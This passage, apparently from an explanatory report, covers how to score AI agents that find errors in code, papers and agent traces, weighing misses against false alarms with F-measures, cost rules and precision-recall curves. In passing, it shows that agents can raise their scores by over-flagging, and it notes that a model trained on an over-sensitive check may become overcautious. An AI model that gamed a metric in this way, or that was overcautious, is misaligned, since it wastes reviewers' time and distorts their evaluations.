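| Include inputs verified as clean | Only the false-alarm rate, unless the base rate is known | No |
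| Pool several agents' findings | Yes, for agents whose reports were all checked | Only relative to the pool |

Checking by hand is the most direct answer to the objection, because it measures q. A team can check a sample instead of every report. About 100 unmatched reports per agent are enough to estimate the share of real errors to within ten percentage points, while with the 20 in GUITAR-Bench's check the margin is more than 20 points. Agreement among the developers in CR-Bench-v2 was low, so a team should write down what counts as an error before checking. Replaying the fault, as Wang and colleagues did, relies less on opinion. The checkers should not know which agent made a report.

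Hand checks give little information about recall, because the only errors they add to the answer key are ones that some agent has already found. Bianchi and colleagues therefore also had to insert mistakes into papers.

Benchmark makers know where the inserted errors are, so they can measure recall on them, although natural errors may be harder to find. The measured precision is still a minimum, because the input may already have contained other errors.

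If an input has no errors, every report on it is a false alarm, and nobody has to judge the reports one by one. Clean inputs can't be used to measure recall, though, and to get precision from them, an evaluator also needs the agent's recall and the share of inputs that are faulty in normal use. The inputs must also really be clean, which is realistic for a short program with a full specification but hardly for a scientific paper. In MedQA+, the judge decided that 48% of the sampled false alarms on texts the dataset marks as correct were real medical errors.

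Pooling merges the confirmed findings of several agents into one key. The result is longer than any single agent's key, but agents tend to miss the same errors. GUITAR-Bench can be used to measure how much a pooled key would miss, because the full list of inserted defects is known. The six models in the simple harness together found 53 of the 95 defects. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 by itself, and all seven agents together found 77. Claude Code's recall would have been 90% instead of 73% if the key had contained only those 77.

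Statisticians sometimes estimate the number of undiscovered items from the overlap between two searches. Claude Code found 69 defects, including 45 of the 53 (85%) that the other models found together. If it had found 85% of all defects, the total would be 69/0.85, or about 81. The true total is 95. The estimate is too low because the agents often miss the same defects.

Pooling also puts new agents at a disadvantage. If a new agent finds a real error that no agent in the pool found, the error is missing from the key and the report counts as a false alarm. The makers of a pooled benchmark therefore have to check each new agent's unmatched reports and add the real errors to the key, which lowers the recall of every agent tested earlier.

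For most benchmarks, it is best to measure recall on inserted errors and to estimate precision by checking a sample of all reports by hand. For Claude Code with Opus 5.5, this gives a recall of 73% on inserted errors and a precision of roughly 69% on errors of any origin. An evaluator should publish the two figures separately, because an F1 computed from them would mix two different sets of errors.

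## How should misses be weighed against false alarms?

F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but few users do. A team that guards a bank's software may prefer a hundred wasted checks to one missed security hole, while a programmer who has to read every comment on a small change may prefer to miss a minor bug. An evaluator can change how the formula weights precision and recall, or assign a value to each outcome and use those values instead of F1.

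### The weighted F-measure

The weighted version of F1 has a parameter β (beta) that sets how much recall counts. With P for precision and R for recall,

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

With one-to-one matching and M matches, this equals

Fβ = (1 + β²)M / ((1 + β²)M + false alarms + β² × misses).

For a fixed number of matches, a miss counts as much as β² false alarms. Setting β to 1 gives F1. In F2 a miss counts as four false alarms, and in F0.5 as a quarter of one.

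| Reviewer of the 40-step trace | F0.5 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (2 reports, 2 matches) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Balanced (5 reports, 4 matches) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Over-flagging (20 reports, 5 matches) | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Flagging all 40 steps | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The cautious reviewer scores higher than the over-flagging one on F1 but lower on F2. Their scores are equal when a miss counts as two false alarms (β = 1.41). Once a miss counts as more than 11 false alarms, the over-flagging reviewer also outscores the balanced one, whose score is the same at every β because its precision and recall are equal. A high β also rewards flagging everything, which outscores the cautious reviewer on F3, so the score for flagging everything is a fair baseline only for scores computed at the same β.

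*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that scan code for security holes, uses F3 as its main score because a missed vulnerability carries far more risk than a false alarm. A scanner that finds 90% of the vulnerabilities with a precision of 30% has an F3 of 0.75, and one that finds 40% with a precision of 90% has an F3 of 0.42. F1 would rank the second scanner higher, at 0.55 against 0.45. In code with 100 vulnerabilities, the first scanner would find 50 more than the second and raise about 206 more false alarms. Checking about four more false alarms for each extra vulnerability found seems worthwhile if attackers could exploit it.

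The choice of β also changes how commercial products rank. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 code-review tools by what developers did after reading the tools' comments on public projects. A comment counts as correct if the developer then made a matching change, and a miss is a problem the developer fixed without a prompt from the tool. The table shows the leaders for one month in spring 2026.

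| Score | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Cubic, 75.5% | Greptile, 72.6% | Cursor, 68.6% |
| F0.5 | Cubic, 67.2% | Greptile, 60.9% | Gemini, 59.5% |
| F1 | Cubic, 57.6% | Qodo, 53.0% | Gemini, 52.8% |
| F2 | CodeRabbit, 50.8% | Cubic, 50.5% | Qodo, 49.3% |
| Recall | CodeRabbit, 49.9% | Qodo, 47.2% | Cubic, 46.6% |

Greptile is second on precision but not among the top five on F1. (One of the paper's authors works for Greptile, and most of the others work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark.) By these figures, CodeRabbit does better than Cubic once a miss counts as more than about three and a half false alarms. A team can't use the leaderboard to choose between those two unless it knows whether its own ratio is above or below that.

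Zhang and colleagues also scored 11 of the tools on 50 changes for which experts had listed the problems. The two rankings by precision agreed fairly well (rank correlation 0.69), but the two rankings by F1 did not (−0.05). Agreement rose steadily as precision received more weight. This is a reason to trust a precision ranking more when moving from one benchmark to another, but it does not show which kind of error hurts a given team more.

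β is a poor way to express a price, because the trade it permits depends on the agent's score. The algebra behind the half-of-F1 rule shows that one more report raises expected Fβ if its chance of being right exceeds Fβ / (1 + β²). On F3, an agent that scores 0.80 gains from any report with more than an 8% chance. An agent that scores 0.20 gains from any report with more than a 2% chance, so it can make almost 50 reports for each new match and still improve. An evaluator who chose F3 because a miss seemed nine times as bad as a false alarm probably did not intend that.

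### A price on each report

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, set out a more direct rule for OpenAI's code reviewer, an agent that comments on proposed changes to programs. The expected value of showing a developer one finding is

p × S − V − (1 − p) × A,

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is what a correct finding saves, V is the cost of having a person check it, and A is the further harm if it is a false alarm. The report is worth making if this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(S + A) > V + A, or

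p > (V + A) / (S + A).

Suppose checking a finding takes the reader five minutes and a false alarm does another five minutes' worth of harm. If a correct finding saves an hour, the agent should report anything with more than a 15% chance of being right (10/65). If it saves ten hours, the threshold falls to 1.7%. If it saves four minutes, the break-even probability is above 1, so even a finding that is certain to be correct isn't worth the reader's time. Trębacz and her co-authors likewise write that a correct comment on style can do net harm, for example by pointing out a typo in somebody's personal research notebook.

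This threshold depends only on the consequences of the report, so weak and strong agents should use the same one. Under F1, a weak agent should use a lower threshold than a strong one and send reports it is less sure of.

Summed over a whole list, the value is S times the matches, minus V times the reports, minus A times the false alarms. The balanced reviewer's list is worth 4S − 5V − A, and the over-flagging reviewer's is worth 5S − 20V − 15A. The longer list is better only if

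S > 15V + 14A.

Finding the one additional fault must be worth more than 15 checks plus the harm from 14 false alarms. If each check (V) takes five minutes and each false alarm (A) wastes another five, the total is 145 minutes.

| Saving per fault found | Break-even probability | Cautious | Balanced | Over-flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 33% | 40 | 70 | −50 |
| 1 hour | 15% | 110 | 210 | 125 |
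| 10 hours | 1.7% | 1,190 | 2,370 | 2,825 |

The last three columns give the net value in minutes. At 25 minutes per fault, the over-flagging reviewer wastes more time than it saves. At one hour, it beats the cautious reviewer, even though F1 ranks the cautious reviewer higher. At ten hours, it has the highest net value of all the reviewers.

The rule depends on good estimates of its four terms, but Trębacz and colleagues put no numbers on them and call the balance they chose "an opinionated guess". The rule also assumes that the twentieth false alarm does no more harm than the first, but in practice readers give up. If the over-flagging reviewer's 20 reports are in random order and a developer stops halfway through, they will have seen 2.5 real faults on average, fewer than the four on the balanced reviewer's short list. Pereira and colleagues use the ratio of useful comments to noise as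 a proxy for developers' trust, and warn that a low ratio can tire developers until they abandon the tool.

### When false alarms cost more

OpenAI prioritizes precision in the reviewer that its customers and engineers use. It argues that people bypass a noisy check, which then catches nothing, so it accepted somewhat lower recall. Users can shift the balance with written instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many findings as possible.

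Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This resembles a precision figure, although an author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. It doesn't measure missed bugs, which also matter because, as Trębacz and her co-authors warn, a team may take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. That habit becomes more dangerous as recall falls.

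False alarms can also be worse than misses when an error-finder's output feeds an experiment. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a phone can recover from a mistake. They restored the phone to its state just after another agent's first error and let the new agent continue. To find first errors in many traces, they used Gemini Flash 3.0 as both a detector, which read ten screenshots at a time and proposed faulty steps, and a verifier, which re-examined each proposal and could reject it.

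If this procedure misses an error, the benchmark loses one test case. If it labels a correct step as the error, the test starts from a state that needs no recovery, and every result from that case is wrong. Lim and colleagues therefore tuned both stages for precision.

| Stage | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 87.2% | 51.6% | 76.6% | 64.9% | 56.2% |
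| Detector and verifier | 90.8% | 50.8% | 78.4% | 65.2% | 55.7% |

The verifier cut the share of wrong labels by more than a quarter, from 12.8% to 9.2%, but F1 barely changed and F2 fell.

Low recall affected which errors became test cases, as well as how many. The procedure found 70% of the errors made by Qwen3-VL-2B, a weak model, but only 38% of those made by Mobile-Agent-v3-32B. Lim and colleagues attribute the variation to weaker models' cruder mistakes, which are easier to detect. If so, the test cases contain too few subtle errors. Consistent with this, 47% of the automatically labelled cases are obvious errors, in which the agent keeps repeating a failed action, compared with 22.5% of the cases that people labelled. But the two sets also draw on different agents, which could explain some of the difference.

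### When misses cost more

OpenAI reverses its priorities for the automatic checks it uses while training models to write code, trying to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerating over-sensitive checks. The cost rule explains why, since V is close to zero when no person reads the findings. In the example with a one-hour saving, setting V to zero lowers the break-even probability from 15% to 8%.

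False alarms still do some harm in training. A model that learns to pass an over-sensitive check may become too cautious or adopt a stilted style. Trębacz and her co-authors give this as a reason to keep the training check separate from the deployed reviewer.

Recall also takes priority over precision where one miss can do serious harm, as in *RealVuln*'s security scans, or where a benchmark can measure recall better than precision. Wang and colleagues made recall the main score of GUITAR-Bench and used precision to check that the leading agent had not simply reported more. Prioritizing recall makes sense for applications with many unlisted defects, because the measured precision is then only a lower bound on the true precision.

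Whether it matters more to avoid misses or false alarms depends on how the list of errors will be used. OpenAI applies both priorities to checking code, because a busy person reads the list in one case and a program reads it in the other.

### What more recall cost in one comparison

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from which readers can work out the trade-off for higher recall. Its agent, developed at Alibaba, divides a code change by file, gives the model a small set of search tools, and then runs a filter that checks each comment against the changed lines alone and deletes any they contradict. The paper compares the agent with the review commands of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 200 real changes for which engineers had verified 1,505 comments.

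| Model | OpenCodeReview: comments | Precision | Recall | Rival: comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 889 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1,096 | 25.2% | 18.3% | 4,260 | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 820 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 3,742 | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 624 | 30.6% | 12.7% | 2,945 | 8.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 465 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
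| GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |

The table compares OpenCodeReview with Codex in the last row and with Claude Code in the others. With GPT-5.5, OpenCodeReview has higher precision and recall, so it scores better however misses and false alarms are weighted. In the other five rows, its precision is higher (25–38%) but its recall is lower (12–20%). The two Claude Code configurations with the highest recall (23–29%) have a precision of only 7–8%.

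With Opus 4.6, Claude Code matched 134 more of the engineers' comments than OpenCodeReview did, but it made 5,091 more comments. For each additional match, someone has to read 38 more comments, 37 of which are unmatched. If each comment takes five minutes to check and the harm of each false alarm is counted as another five, finding the additional problem must be worth more than six hours of work, which is true for some security flaws but not for an unclear variable name.

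The weighted F-measure gives a less clear answer. OpenCodeReview leads on F1 (0.25 against 0.12) and F2 (0.22 against 0.18), but Claude Code leads on F3 (0.22 against 0.21). F3 nominally counts a miss as nine false alarms, yet it ranks Claude Code higher here despite 37 unmatched comments for each additional match, because both scores are so low.

The comparison may overstate how many false alarms have to come with Claude Code's matches. Some unmatched comments may describe real problems missing from the engineers' list, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Claude Code might also have kept most of its matches under instructions to be more selective. The comparison has only one result per model for each system, so it can't show how either system would perform at another setting.

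### CriticGPT's adjustable length

OpenAI had built a control for this trade-off by 2024, for a much weaker model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise ChatGPT's code and so help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

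Their search procedure used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how highly people would rate a critique. It worked as follows:

1. The critic has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. It writes four alternative versions.
2. The reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 28 critiques.
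4. The procedure picks the critique with the highest total of reward score plus a bonus for each quoted passage.

The size of the bonus sets the balance between misses and false alarms. An additional comment appears in the final critique if it lowers the reward score by less than the bonus, so a larger bonus produces longer critiques with more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two to five quoted passages per critique.

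They could plot the trade-off but could not tell which point on it was best. That would have required training a separate version of ChatGPT with critiques from each setting and comparing the results, which was too expensive. The cost rule has the same gap, because someone still has to find out how much a caught bug is worth.

People who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than any setting of the model alone. They deleted some of its comments, and the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs but caught a similar number of real ones. A second check can improve precision with little loss of recall. OpenCodeReview's filter and AndroidFlux's verifier are based on the same idea.

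### Limits on list length

A benchmark can instead limit how many reports an agent may make. The hit rate at k is the share of inputs for which at least one of an agent's first k reports names the known error. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used this measure with k set to five on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a stated error. They also reported precision, as judged by two language models that had to agree.

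| Model | Reports per paper | Hit rate at 5 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0% | 36.4% |

Even with a limit, agents differ in how much they report. o3 nearly always reported the maximum of five problems, while Claude reported nothing for 65% of the papers. Precision is undefined for an empty list, so Zhang and Abernethy left those papers out of the average. As a result, Claude had the highest precision even though it found the fewest problems. The judges accepted 350 of o3's reports and 293 of Gemini's. For each additional real problem that o3 found, the reader had to check six or seven more reports than with Gemini, far fewer than the 38 in the code-review comparison.

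In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues let an agent submit up to ten excerpts per paper and ask for the most serious first. They also limit the length of each excerpt, since an agent could otherwise quote the whole paper. Because the excerpts are ranked, the benchmark gives a score for every list length up to ten.

| Model | First excerpt | First 3 | First 6 | First 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
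| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

Grok 4 scores higher than DeepSeek if the reader looks at one excerpt, but clearly lower if the reader looks at ten. Gemini's score hardly rises after the sixth excerpt because it typically returned only four. Part of the gap at ten excerpts is therefore due to how many excerpts each model returned.

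These columns also give the probability needed for the cost rule. GPT-5's first excerpt had a 9% chance of locating the inserted error, while each of the last four places in its list added about 2.3 percentage points. If V and A are five minutes each, reading the first excerpt is worthwhile when finding the error is worth at least about 1.8 hours, and reading the last four is worthwhile when it is worth at least about 7.2 hours. This calculation ignores any other real errors that the excerpts may reveal.

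A limit on the number of reported errors works best when every input has one known error. The 40-step trace has five, so a limit of three would cap recall at 0.60 even for a perfect reviewer. A limit of ten would allow five false alarms even if the reviewer found every error.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve shows precision and recall at every list length or level of caution, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a length or level in advance. The stronger of the two hypothetical agents from the discussion of F1, which gave its most suspicious steps probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and so on, has the following curve on the 40-step trace. The last three columns give the expected net value in minutes, again with V and A both set to five minutes.

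| Steps reported | Precision | Recall | 25 minutes per fault | 1 hour per fault | 10 hours per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 17 | 49 | 535 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 42 | 126 | 1,422 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 49 | 165 | 1,947 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 42 | 183 | 2,370 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −250 | −75 | 2,625 |

The same agent should report five steps to the first user, eight to the second and all 40 to the third. Maximizing F1 would have meant reporting five steps to all three. A reader who has the curve can choose how many steps to report without having the benchmark rerun.

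If one agent's curve lies above another's everywhere, the first agent is better for every use. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm. The area under the curve doesn't show whether the curves cross, and it includes stretches that nobody would use, such as reporting all 40 steps when a fault is worth 25 minutes.

The 12 results in the OpenCodeReview comparison come from different models and systems, so although they look like a curve when plotted together, a user can't move from one to another by asking for more or fewer comments. To trace a real curve by varying an agent's instructions, an evaluator must repeat every run for each new set of instructions. Tracing it from the agent's confidence levels takes only one run, but this helps only if those levels separate good reports from bad ones.

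### Severity weights

All these scores count a deleted file and a misspelt comment as one error each. An evaluator can instead weight each error in the answer key by the harm it does. Suppose the deleted file at step 34 gets a weight of 6 and the other four errors get 1 each. The cautious reviewer, who found the errors at steps 6 and 34, then has a weighted recall of 7/10 instead of 2/5. A reviewer who found everything except the deleted file would drop from 4/5 to 4/10.

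Precision is harder to weight because a false alarm has no true severity, only the severity the agent claims. If false alarms were weighted by claimed severity, an agent could reduce the penalty for its guesses by calling them all minor. It is safer to give every false alarm the same penalty, since the reader has to check it either way. This gives the cost rule with a separate S for each fault. Under that rule, an agent should report a 5% chance of a deleted database but may not need to report a typo, even one it is sure of.

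How much weight to give misses and false alarms is a matter of judgement. McAleese and colleagues ask whether a critique that finds one serious bug and makes one false claim is better than a critique with two correct quibbles. They had people rate separately whether a critique covered the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or quibbles, and how helpful it was overall, but did not use a formula to settle the question.

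### What to publish with the scores

The most useful figures are the raw counts of inputs, errors in the answer key, reports the agent made and reports that matched. A reader can compute any Fβ from precision and recall alone, but can't tell from them how many reports somebody has to check. Li and colleagues give the counts, so a reader can divide them to get the figure of 38 comments per additional match.

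Evaluators should also report recall for serious errors separately, and the number of false alarms on sound steps or error-free inputs if they can count these. They should include the agent's instructions and any limit on the length of its list, since both change the balance between misses and false alarms. If a full curve is impractical, results at two or three settings are still better than results at one.

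If the results need a single headline number, the evaluator should choose β, or the values of S, V and A, before seeing the scores and say what use they represent. For the over-flagging reviewer, a complete entry could read: "20 reports on one trace of 40 steps, with no limit on length; five of five faults found; 15 of 35 sound steps wrongly reported; F2 0.63, chosen because a missed fault does about as much harm as four false alarms."
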